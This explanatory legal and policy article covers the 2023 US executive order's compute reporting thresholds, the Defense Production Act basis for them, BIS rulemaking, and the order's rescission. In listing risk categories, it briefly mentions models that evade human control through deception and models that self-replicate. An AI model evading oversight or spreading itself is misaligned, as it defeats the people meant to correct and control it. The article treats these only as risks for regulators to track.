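# Compute reporting thresholds in the 2023 US executive order on AI and their rescission

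## What the 2023 order required and the terms it used

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned tasks to federal agencies, from writing test guidelines to hiring AI specialists. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to make the developers of the largest AI models and the owners of the largest computing clusters report to the federal government. The order measured size by computation, and the threshold for most models was more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that took on the work, sent companies one mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed quarterly reporting that September. The reporting rule was still a proposal when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

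An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it generally needs authority from a statute to bind a private company. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and support industry for national defense. Section 705 of the act authorizes the government to demand information from companies.

### Training compute and speed

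The models at issue are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. A developer trains one by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting those numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute measures how much arithmetic this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of the measure in regulation, defines it as the total number of operations required to train a model, regardless of the type of operation.

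The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) counted two types of operation. An integer operation involves only whole numbers. A floating-point operation involves numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation, as an integer scaled by an exponent, and most AI training today consists of these. The most common step in a neural network multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which could reasonably count as one operation or two. BIS counted it as two in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). A company that counted it as one would have got about half the figure for the same work.

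Training compute is a total, like the distance a car has covered. The speed of the hardware is a different quantity, operations per second (OP/s). To get from speed to total, multiply by time:

training compute = number of machines × operations per second per machine × seconds of training

The order set a total number of operations as the threshold for models and a speed, in operations per second, as the threshold for clusters, since a cluster has a speed once it is switched on, whether or not anyone trains a large model there. A thousand machines that each sustain 10^15 OP/s perform 10^24 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Five hundred of the same machines would need twice as long to reach that total. The usual abbreviations for the two quantities are easy to confuse, because "FLOPs" often means floating-point operations and "FLOPS" means floating-point operations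 per second. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a paper critical of compute thresholds, warns readers about the capital letter.

The main reason to count operations, when the concern is what a model can do, is that developers can estimate the number before they build the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this advantage and two others: there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute, and the people who run or monitor computing facilities may be able to check the figure from outside. The same report advises against using training compute alone. Compute is a poor predictor of risk, in part because it does not account for how widely people use a model, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given result.

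The order's model threshold also left out inference, the computing used to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at that later stage, compares several compute-based regimes, including the 2023 order, and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference. The omission matters because developers can substitute inference compute for training compute. The paper suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might reach a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 if the developer lets it reason for longer or samples many answers to the same question.

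### Clusters, weights and red teams

A computing cluster is a set of machines connected to work on one job. Training a very large model means splitting the arithmetic across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results, so the network between them matters nearly as much as the chips. The order therefore described a cluster by its location (machines in a single datacenter), the speed of its network and its theoretical maximum OP/s for AI training. The machines had to be "transitively connected", which means that if machine A connects to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link.

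The order defined a model weight as a numerical parameter within a model that helps determine its outputs. Training sets the values of these parameters. The weights are a target for theft because they amount to a computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating its training, or retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards. The White House announcement *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (September 2023) described weights as the most essential part of an AI system.

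The order defined AI red-teaming as organized testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. Under this definition, dedicated teams usually do the testing, using adversarial methods. For example, a tester might spend days trying to get a model to give useful instructions for making a pathogen. The definition also covers discriminatory outputs and unexpected behavior.

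### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The reporting duty covered what the order called dual-use foundation models. "Dual-use" comes from export control, where officials apply it to goods with both civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is a general model on which others build particular applications. Section 3(k) of the order gave the compound term five elements, and a model had to satisfy all of them:

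1. Its developer trained it on broad data. A system that has seen only chess games would fail here.
2. It "generally uses self-supervision". In self-supervised training the data supply their own answers, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text, so nobody has to label examples by hand. The word "generally" leaves room for the other methods that developers add afterwards.
3. It contains at least tens of billions of parameters. This is the only size requirement in the definition, and a loose one: nothing in the text settles whether a model with 12 billion qualifies.
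4. It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
5. It performs very well, or would do so after some easy modification, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the country's economic security, or public health or safety nationwide.

The order gave three examples for the fifth element. The first was a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was a model that enables powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across many targets. The third was a model that permits the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The drafters introduced these with "such as", so other serious risks could count too.

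Under the definition's closing sentence, a model qualified even if its developer provided it to users with technical safeguards against the dangerous uses. A company could not avoid the definition by showing that its chatbot refused to discuss nerve agents. The definition turned on the model's underlying capability, which is also why it included the phrase about easy modification.

None of those five elements mentions training compute, and the fifth is difficult to assess in advance. Developers learn whether a model performs well at dangerous tasks by testing it, mostly once it exists, but Biden wanted reports on training that companies were still planning. The order therefore applied its reporting duty to companies developing, or demonstrating an intent to develop, *potential* dual-use foundation models. Section 4.2(b) also required the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update,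 technical conditions for the models and clusters subject to reporting, and it set interim thresholds to apply until the Secretary had defined them.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and its compute threshold do not fit together perfectly. The interim reporting requirement applied to "any model" above the threshold, which on a literal reading includes a huge model with no dangerous capability. In the Federal Register notice, BIS described its requirements as intended for dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, which suggests that a model had to meet both the definition and the conditions. Yet BIS again proposed to require reporting for any training run above the threshold. In practice, then, compute determined who had to report, while the definition described the models the government hoped to find through those reports.

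### What section 4.2(a) required

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting requirements. Model developers had to provide information on three subjects "on an ongoing basis".

Companies had to report their ongoing or planned activities in training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models. They had to include the physical and cybersecurity measures they took to protect the integrity of the training process against "sophisticated threats", such as an intruder who tampers with a model during training.

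They also had to report who owned and who possessed the weights of any such model, and how they protected those weights. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, since a developer may keep its weights on another company's servers.

The remaining subject was red-team testing. Companies were to hand over the results of tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, together with a description of what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as fixes that improved a model's test performance. NIST, however, had 270 days to write its guidance, three times as long as Commerce had to start collecting reports. For the interval the order named four topics on which companies had to disclose the results of any red-team testing they had conducted:

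- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation, meaning a model's ability to copy or spread itself

The duty to report test results covered only tests a company had conducted. A company that had run no tests on biological weapons had no results to send, and nothing in section 4.2(a) required it to run any. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) objects that even while the order was in force, companies never had to perform specific evaluations or report the emergence of particular capabilities. This is right about evaluations but needs a small qualification about capabilities, since a company would have had to report a dangerous capability that it found in a red-team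 test on one of the four topics.

The administration described the order as requiring more than its text did. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) said the order would make companies prove their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them. The White House fact sheet issued that day, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said developers would share the results of all red-team safety tests. Section 4.2(a) created only a duty to inform, with no standard of proof and no power to hold back a release.

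Cluster owners had a separate duty to report much less information. Companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report doing so, including the cluster's existence, location and total available computing power. This applied whether or not they trained models. A firm that only rented out machines would have had to report its cluster, though this provision did not require it to identify its tenants. (Section 4.2(c), which rested on a different statute, directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models.) A company that owned a large cluster and trained large models on it had to report both sets of information.

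### From voluntary commitments to a legal duty

Much of this list first appeared in voluntary commitments. According to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), the administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on 21 July 2023, and eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined on 12 September. Under the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team their models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use and self-replication, protect unreleased weights, and work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities with governments. The order's four interim topics closely match the red-teaming list but omit its fifth item, societal risks such as bias.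 The scope changed more than the topics did. The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of existing models. Companies could reasonably disagree about which models met that standard, and the order replaced it with a numerical threshold. The companies had intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration had described them from the start as a first step toward binding obligations.

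The order lasted a little under fifteen months. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it in one line of a long list of canceled Biden-era actions. BIS gave the dates of its survey and comment period in the Federal Register notice.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which gives Commerce 90 days to require reports |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models |
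| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes its proposed rule for quarterly reporting |
| 11 October 2024 | The period for public comments on the proposed rule closes |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |

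## The Defense Production Act as authority to demand information

Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act as a whole and did not name the provision that let Commerce demand reports. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, an Institute for Law & AI review of federal powers, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) inferred that it was section 705. The order's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely matches that section's wording, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had spoken publicly of using the act to run a survey. BIS confirmed this in September 2024, when it quoted section 705 in its Federal Register notice.

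The surviving parts of the DPA vary widely in how much they compel companies. Title I lets the government require a company to fill defense orders ahead of other customers' orders, and to allocate scarce materials. Title III offers loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including section 705. According to a Lawfare analysis of the act's use on AI companies, the law's reach depends entirely on what the government is demanding, since Congress designed the core powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories. Demanding reports is among the milder uses of the act.

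Even so, *The AI Executive Order*, a November 2023 client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, identified the president's power to compel these disclosures as the open question about the order. For the demand to be lawful, section 705 must cover the information, the purpose must count as national defense under the act, the president must have delegated the power to Commerce, and BIS must have followed its own survey regulations.

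### What section 705 allows

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation can impose a standing duty on a whole class of companies, while a subpoena is a formal demand to a particular one. "Or otherwise" allows other methods, such as a questionnaire sent with a letter. The president may also inspect books and premises, take sworn testimony, and require people to keep records. BIS's proposed 2024 rule used only a fraction of this authority, providing for notifications and written answers but not inspections.

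The main limit on the President's demands for information under section 705 is that they must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the act. A demand must therefore support the government's work under the rest of the DPA. For example, the government can ask titanium producers how much they make if it needs the answer to decide whether to subsidize production under Title III. Whether it can ask an AI developer for the results of testing a model for biological weapons risks depends on which task under the act the results would help with.

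In 2003, Congress added a sentence to the Act stating that the power to obtain information includes gathering it for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" in support of national defense. Since then, BIS has not needed a pending loan or contract to justify its questions, because a study of an industry's capacity is itself a proper use of the power.

Section 705 also limits the power to demand information. It requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that, before an inquiry begins, a competent authority has defined its scope and purpose and no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

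### What counts as national defense

In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, "national defense" extends well beyond the armed forces. It covers military and energy production, stockpiling, space, homeland security, certain help to foreign nations, and activities directly related to these. It also covers emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, which includes computer systems whose loss would debilitate national security, the economy or public health.

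*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a critique of Biden's use of the act published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, traces how Congress expanded the act's definition of "national defense". The definition originally covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added space in 1970, energy in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The final amendments, in 2009, which Mehra describes as relatively minor, may be the most important for AI because they added "homeland security". Under the act, that term includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States and to reduce the country's vulnerability to them.

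Two of the order's four interim testing topics fit this language fairly well. A model that helps a terrorist group obtain a biological weapon is relevant to homeland security, and a model that finds and exploits software flaws is relevant to protecting infrastructure. Discriminatory outputs, which the order's definition of red-teaming also covered, do not obviously fit the language.

### How the power reached BIS

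Section 705 gives its powers to the president. Barack Obama delegated them to agency heads in the White House's *Executive Order 13603* (2012), which is still the general instrument for assigning DPA functions. Section 104(d)(2) of that order requires the Secretary of Commerce to analyze whether the industrial base can support national defense. Section 802(a) gives agency heads the president's Title VII powers for carrying out their delegated authorities. Section 802(b) lets them delegate those powers further, and Commerce delegated them to BIS.

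The delegation has one weak point. The subpoena provision in Obama's order lists the parts of the order for which agencies may use subpoenas, and the industry analyses in section 104 are not on the list. A company that resisted a BIS subpoena could have argued that Commerce never received the power to issue subpoenas for those analyses. BIS would have had two decent replies. The order introduces the list with "shall include", which need not mean that the list is complete, and one of the listed parts gives Commerce authority over most industrial materials and services. The initial duty to answer rests on regulation, so the problem would not have affected it.

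The revocation of Biden's order did not affect this delegation. President Trump amended it in March 2026, but only to let the Energy Secretary share certain powers over energy supply that Commerce had held. The amending order also confirmed that agency heads may use powers already delegated to them without first making a recommendation to the president. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes Obama's order as a standing framework rather than an emergency measure.

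### The duty to answer, penalties and confidentiality

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its procedures into part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations through *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015). These regulations carry out the Act's instruction on scope by barring BIS from sending a survey until it has established a purpose consistent with the Act and checked that it does not already have adequate data from an authoritative source. BIS reprints the regulations for companies that receive its surveys.

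Every recipient must then give a complete answer by the deadline. Recipients cannot give aggregate figures when a question asks for specific ones, or withhold information because of a confidentiality agreement with a customer. BIS may exempt a recipient that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject of the survey, or has been in business for less than a year. The exemption for new businesses is sensible for a survey of metal foundries but odd for AI, where a new company with enough money can start training a very large model within months.

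If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful failure to comply is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a company able to train a model above the 10^26 threshold, so its executives would be more concerned about prison or a contempt order.

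Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing information companies hand over if the president deems it confidential or the company has asked them to keep it confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer. BIS goes further than the statute requires and deems every survey response confidential.

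The law protects this information more strongly from competitors and the public than from other federal agencies. A repealed paragraph on information from the price controls of the early 1950s, still printed in the U.S. Code, expressly barred disclosure to other agencies. The current subsection has no such prohibition, and BIS routinely conducts surveys for other departments, so an AI developer that answered BIS had good reason to expect that the Defense Department might see its answers.

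### Why BIS wanted data on AI models

BIS still had to connect AI models with the act's purposes, and its reasoning in the Federal Register notice begins with military products. Manufacturers already use AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more maneuverable and accurate, to remove noise from satellite and radar signals, and to detect cyberattacks faster. Dual-use foundation models could improve all of these. Foreign industries and governments are working to put such models into their own defense systems, so American defense contractors will need to do the same to remain competitive. Here BIS relied on a finding in the act's declaration of policy, in the U.S. Code (2023), that the overall competitiveness of American industry deeply affects the capacity the government relies on for military production.

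From this BIS derived four reasons for collecting information.

| Concern | Information BIS wanted | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Supply to defense contractors | How many companies are developing the models, plan to, or have the hardware to do so, and what the models are like | Stimulating development, or supporting particular types of model |
| Reliability | How developers train models to respond to different inputs, and how they test safety and reliability | Deciding where defense products can safely use a model |
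| Resistance to cyberattack | Developers' security measures, resources and practices | Deciding which models are secure enough for essential products |
| Use by adversaries | Dangerous capabilities, including red-team results on the order's four topics | Investing in countermeasures and in safeguards against theft or misuse |

The supply argument is an ordinary use of the DPA, because the government cannot decide whether to encourage production of something without knowing who makes it. The reliability and cyberattack arguments resemble a careful buyer's concerns. A model that behaves unpredictably in a missile launcher could kill someone, and a model that an enemy can disable is of little use in a war. BIS stretched the comparison to a buyer somewhat, since it wanted this information whether or not anyone proposed to sell the model for defense work.

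The argument about use by adversaries is different because it treats the model itself as a possible danger to the country. BIS tied this danger to the act by arguing that test results would show whether the defense industrial base needed investment to counteract dangerous capabilities. That justification was roundabout, and a more direct one was available in the statute. The act's definition of national defense includes a sentence on emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure, which is the language closest to the threats BIS described, but BIS left it out when quoting the definition.

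The supply argument also fits poorly with the 10^26 threshold. BIS estimated that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters. Most of the companies that supplied the AI in its examples of aircraft and radar would not have had to report. A study of what defense contractors could buy in 2024 would have started with the models they were already buying. BIS could answer that the government has to plan for the next generation of technology before it arrives. That is a fair point, but a threshold that covers only the largest models makes more sense as a way to find dangerous ones.

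### Comparison with ordinary surveys

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long used section 705 to study industries. Its *Strategic Materials Survey*, conducted with the Defense Department, examined supply chains for magnesium, titanium, carbon fiber materials and several rare earth elements, mainly to help the department understand the health and competitiveness of its suppliers. Bullock and colleagues mention a 2022 assessment of the supply chains for information and communications technology, and an August 1994 assessment of the American AI sector. The subject of the 2024 survey was therefore not entirely new.

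According to the Federal Register notice, most BIS surveys ask about employment, suppliers, finances, production, research spending and competitive outlook, sometimes with a few unusual questions for a particular industry. The AI reports would instead have centered on how companies protected their model weights and what their red teams had found. An ordinary survey also goes to a sample of an industry's suppliers and customers, and BIS uses the answers to write a study. The regulations define a survey as a request for data to support both an assessment of a sector or technology and "the development of a corresponding study". The 2024 proposal would have added a section to those regulations for "on-going reporting", with quarterly notifications and no planned final study.

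### Objections and replies

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the order's legality from the start, as did twenty states in a February 2024 filing. The critics argued, among other things, that the DPA concerns production, not restriction, and that AI does not present a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues call both arguments legally dubious. The statute supports their view on emergencies, because section 705 does not require one and the act's declaration of policy calls for assessing industry in peacetime too. A duty to report also does not stop a company from training or releasing anything.

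Mehra makes a more careful case, accepting that the broad language of section 705 would give a president considerable discretion but stressing that the information must serve the administration of the act. She reads the act's purpose as making critical goods and services available for national defense. Presidents have used it for masks, ventilators and minerals, which were or might have been in short supply. AI is not in short supply, and she thought the order's demands looked more like preparation for future regulation than support for production.

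Her account of the order's purpose is less persuasive. She argues that the order rested on vague concerns about ethical development, labeling of AI content, discrimination and worker displacement. The passages she quotes come from the opening statements of purpose and policy, which covered a wide-ranging order. Section 4.2(a) had its own purpose of ensuring the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. She also does not address the four reasons that BIS had published four months before her paper. She reads the act more strictly than recent administrations of either party have. She considers both Trump's use of it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and Biden's use of it to speed up infant formula production to be beyond its scope.

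Mehra bases her view of how close the connection with defense must be on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision about an order that President Clinton issued under a government procurement statute. She reads it as requiring a clear "nexus" between an order and the purposes of the law behind it. The court set Clinton's order aside because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the case supports a strict nexus test less than she suggests. The idea is still sound enough, and BIS's long explanation seems written to meet such a test.

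Mehra also thinks that courts would probably defer to President Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. If she is right, section 705 can support compulsory disclosures about AI models, and the main defect in Biden's order was the reason he gave for requiring them, which a future administration could fix with a better explanation.

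A separate difficulty is that BIS wanted reports indefinitely. Bullock and colleagues note that the government has most often used section 705 for surveys of specific industries, and using an old power in a new way tends to invite suspicion. The statute's text favors BIS. It allows the president to "require such reports" by regulation, without limiting them to a single occasion, and under the declaration of policy in the U.S. Code, agencies responsible for defense acquisition should "continuously assess" the industrial base. A study once a decade would also be poorly suited to an industry that changes every few months.

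BIS had a weaker legal basis for one of the topics it proposed to ask about. Besides the order's three subjects, its rule would have covered "other information" on the safety and reliability of models, or on activities and risks that raise national security concerns. The notice cited section 4.2(a)(i) of the order as the source of this topic, but that section does not contain it. Such an open category is hard to reconcile with the requirement to define the scope of an inquiry in advance, and a company seeking to challenge the rule might well have started there.

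Critics could also invoke the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, courts hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency a power of great economic or political significance unless the statute is clear. Mehra argues that compliance could be expensive and delay products, though she acknowledges that specific dollar amounts are not readily available. She cites the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024 as evidence of political significance.

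The available figures do not support her argument about cost. BIS estimated a burden of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 of them. Even if the true burden were ten times higher and every hour cost $500, the total would be $25 million a year, spread across some of the richest companies in the world. The number of state bills shows that AI regulation in general was politically important, but not that every questionnaire about AI raises a major question. The major questions doctrine would have had far more force against a rule requiring a federal license before release. According to a second Lawfare article, from 2026, the DPA is unlikely to be a stable basis for a government system to review models, and such a system would require much more authority under the statute than a reporting duty does.

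The remaining objection is that compulsory reports violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Mehra does not rely on this objection. Courts have generally allowed the government to require factual information about a business, as in tax and securities filings. They are more skeptical when a law makes a company express opinions on contested subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Most of what BIS wanted was closer to factual information, such as where the weights were, who held them, and what a test found. Its reports were also confidential, whereas California would have published the companies' answers. A question asking developers what risks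 they thought their models posed to society would have been easier to challenge.

No court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments. Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit against the reporting requirement as of July 2024, and Trump revoked the order six months later, before BIS had issued a final rule that anyone could challenge. A freedom-of-information suit about the January 2024 survey concerned access to its records, not BIS's power to demand answers. On the statute's text alone, the government had a good case for asking who was training very large models and how they protected those models. Its case for demanding test results on dangerous capabilities was reasonable but less certain, and its case for the open-ended topic was weak.

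### Foreign customers of cloud providers

A study of American industrial capacity gives the government little reason to ask about a foreign company's training run, even one on computers in Virginia. Biden used a different statute for these runs, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets a president who has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and it is the usual basis for economic sanctions.

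The relevant emergency, over malicious cyber activity, dated from 2015. Trump relied on it on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, to direct Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order told Commerce to propose that providers also report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The reports had to identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. Under section 4.2(d), foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their own foreign customers. Section 4.2(e) gave Commerce the president's IEEPA powers to carry this out.

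Under the DPA scheme, developers reported on themselves, while under the IEEPA scheme, cloud providers reported on their customers. IEEPA also has much harsher penalties, with criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. However, it requires a foreign element. The 2026 Lawfare article dismisses IEEPA as a basis for reviewing American companies' models, arguing that this would require a stretched interpretation that courts would probably reject. The cloud proposal avoided this problem because it dealt only with foreign customers.

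BIS published the proposed cloud rule on 29 January 2024, three days after it issued the mandatory survey to AI developers, and took comments until 29 April. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation withdrew the president's instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs, but Trump's 2021 order requiring Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers remained in effect.

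## Setting the thresholds and working out what crosses them

The power to demand reports did not settle who had to send them. Section 4.2(b) of Biden's order, in the text published by the White House, set three interim thresholds. Reporting applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
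- any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 OP/s for training AI, if its machines stood in a single datacenter on a network faster than 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second, or 100 Gbit/s

The model and cluster thresholds applied independently, so a company had to report a model that crossed the model threshold even if the cluster used to train it fell below the cluster threshold.

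The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one because it aimed at narrower models. Biological sequences are the ordered units that make up DNA, RNA and proteins, and a model that learns from them can help predict or design such molecules. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) is an annotated copy of the order from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In it, Tim Fist argues that people could soon do serious damage with narrow biological models, such as a drug-finding system run "in reverse" to find harmful substances. His example doesn't fully fit the order's wording, because a drug-finding model may learn from the chemical structures of small molecules, which are not biological sequences. The order also left "primarily" undefined, so the threshold for a model trained on a mixture of proteins and scientific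 papers could differ by a factor of a thousand depending on how the word was read.

These thresholds were all temporary. Commerce had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence before replacing them with its own conditions, which it then had to keep up to date. BIS never adopted the replacements it proposed, so the interim thresholds applied until the order was rescinded.

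### Why officials chose 10^26

A senior administration official said the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and described it as mainly a measure for the next generation of models, CIO Dive reported. Paul Scharre, CNAS's director of studies, attended a briefing on the order and gave a slightly stronger account in the TIME article *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023). He said an official had indicated that the threshold would not cover current models but would probably cover the next leading ones.

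Officials therefore chose 10^26 by looking at the size of existing models. They did not claim to know how much compute makes a model dangerous, and nobody else knew either. Scharre told Henshall that experts did not know how to define a sufficiently dangerous model, and he called computing power a "crude proxy" for capability. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* describes the threshold as arbitrary, which is fair in the sense that a model does not change abruptly when its training compute reaches 10^26 operations.

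There was still a reason to set the threshold just above the largest existing models. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains, performance tends to rise with training compute, with occasional surprising leaps. Developers and outside researchers had already spent months with the models then on sale, so surprises were more likely to come from larger ones. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who used the same threshold in a bill, similarly wrote in a letter quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* that it excluded many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm.

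The threshold was not far above the compute used to train existing models. CNAS cites leaked information that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading public model of the time, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Reaching the threshold from there would take about 2.3 doublings. Scharre put the doubling time for large models at roughly ten months, while Henshall cites an estimate of six months from the research organization Epoch. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest models would have reached 10^26 around May 2024 at the faster rate and around February 2025 at the slower one. In September 2024, ABC News reported that no publicly available model had reached the threshold, though some companies had probably started to build one that would. The officials' forecast was reasonable, but the order was close to being rescinded before the public could see the kind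 of models they had in mind.

CIO Dive and ABC News both misreported the training threshold as a speed, 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*. A machine that fast would finish a threshold-sized training run in one second and would be a million times faster than the order's threshold for computing clusters.

The duty to update the thresholds was meant to account for the pace of the field. Scharre pointed out that any threshold based on computation would have to change over time, and that the order anticipated this. But the order did not specify whether the thresholds should rise or fall. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that updates might limit how many more companies the rule would cover, which implies raising the thresholds as more developers reached them. Yet better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, which is a reason to lower them. Raising the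 thresholds keeps attention on the newest models, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous after a competitor trains a bigger one.

### What BIS proposed to change

BIS kept the 10^26 figure in its September 2024 proposal and made most of its changes to the cluster threshold.

| Subject | Order's interim threshold | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run using more than 10^26 operations |
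| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single datacenter | No condition |
| Cluster speed | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 OP/s for training AI | Theoretical maximum above 10^20 OP/s for AI training, without sparsity |

BIS did not explain these changes in its notice, but their effects are fairly easy to work out.

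Raising the network requirement to 300 Gbit/s leaves out clusters whose machines communicate at, say, 200 Gbit/s. Such a cluster might have a very high theoretical speed but still be poor at training one large model, because its chips would spend too much time waiting for each other's results. The change therefore focuses the rule on hardware designed for large training runs. However, the rule would not cover a slower-linked cluster even if its developer found a way to train well on it.

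Removing the location condition, by contrast, extends reporting to more clusters. Suppose a company has two buildings on one campus, each with machines capable of 6 × 10^19 OP/s, and a fast network between them. If each building is a separate datacenter (the order did not define the word), neither reaches the interim threshold of 10^20 OP/s. Under the proposed rule, the two form one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s, and the owner has to report it. The change closes a loophole, since a company could otherwise avoid reporting by splitting its cluster between buildings.

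BIS was less clear about how far apart the buildings can be. The proposed regulation refers to "data center networking", while BIS's explanation of it refers only to "networking". A fiber link between two cities is more easily described as "networking" than as "data center networking". BIS also did not specify where to measure the 300 Gbit/s. Two buildings connected by ten parallel 100 Gbit/s links could count as two clusters if the owner measures each link, or as one if the owner measures their combined capacity of 1,000 Gbit/s.

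Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications involving a model's zero weights, provided there are enough of them in a regular pattern that the chip can recognize. NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, says this doubles the speed of standard operations on the part of the chip that does most of the AI arithmetic. Developers generally cannot use the feature while training a model, but a "theoretical maximum" might still include the doubled speed. The proposed rule excluded it, so clusters that would reach 10^20 OP/s only with sparsity do not meet the threshold.

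The change for biological models removed them from the quarterly scheme unless they also exceeded 10^26 operations. BIS said it would cover those above 10^23 in a separate survey. Separating them made sense if biological developers needed different questions, but it meant that models between the two thresholds would be covered only if BIS sent the survey.

### Estimating a model's training compute

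A company planning a training run could not count its operations in advance one by one. For language models, developers usually rely on an estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the number of training tokens is the amount of text the model processes during training, including repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which count as two operations because the estimate follows BIS's convention of counting them separately. The training software then works backward through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

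Take a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^26

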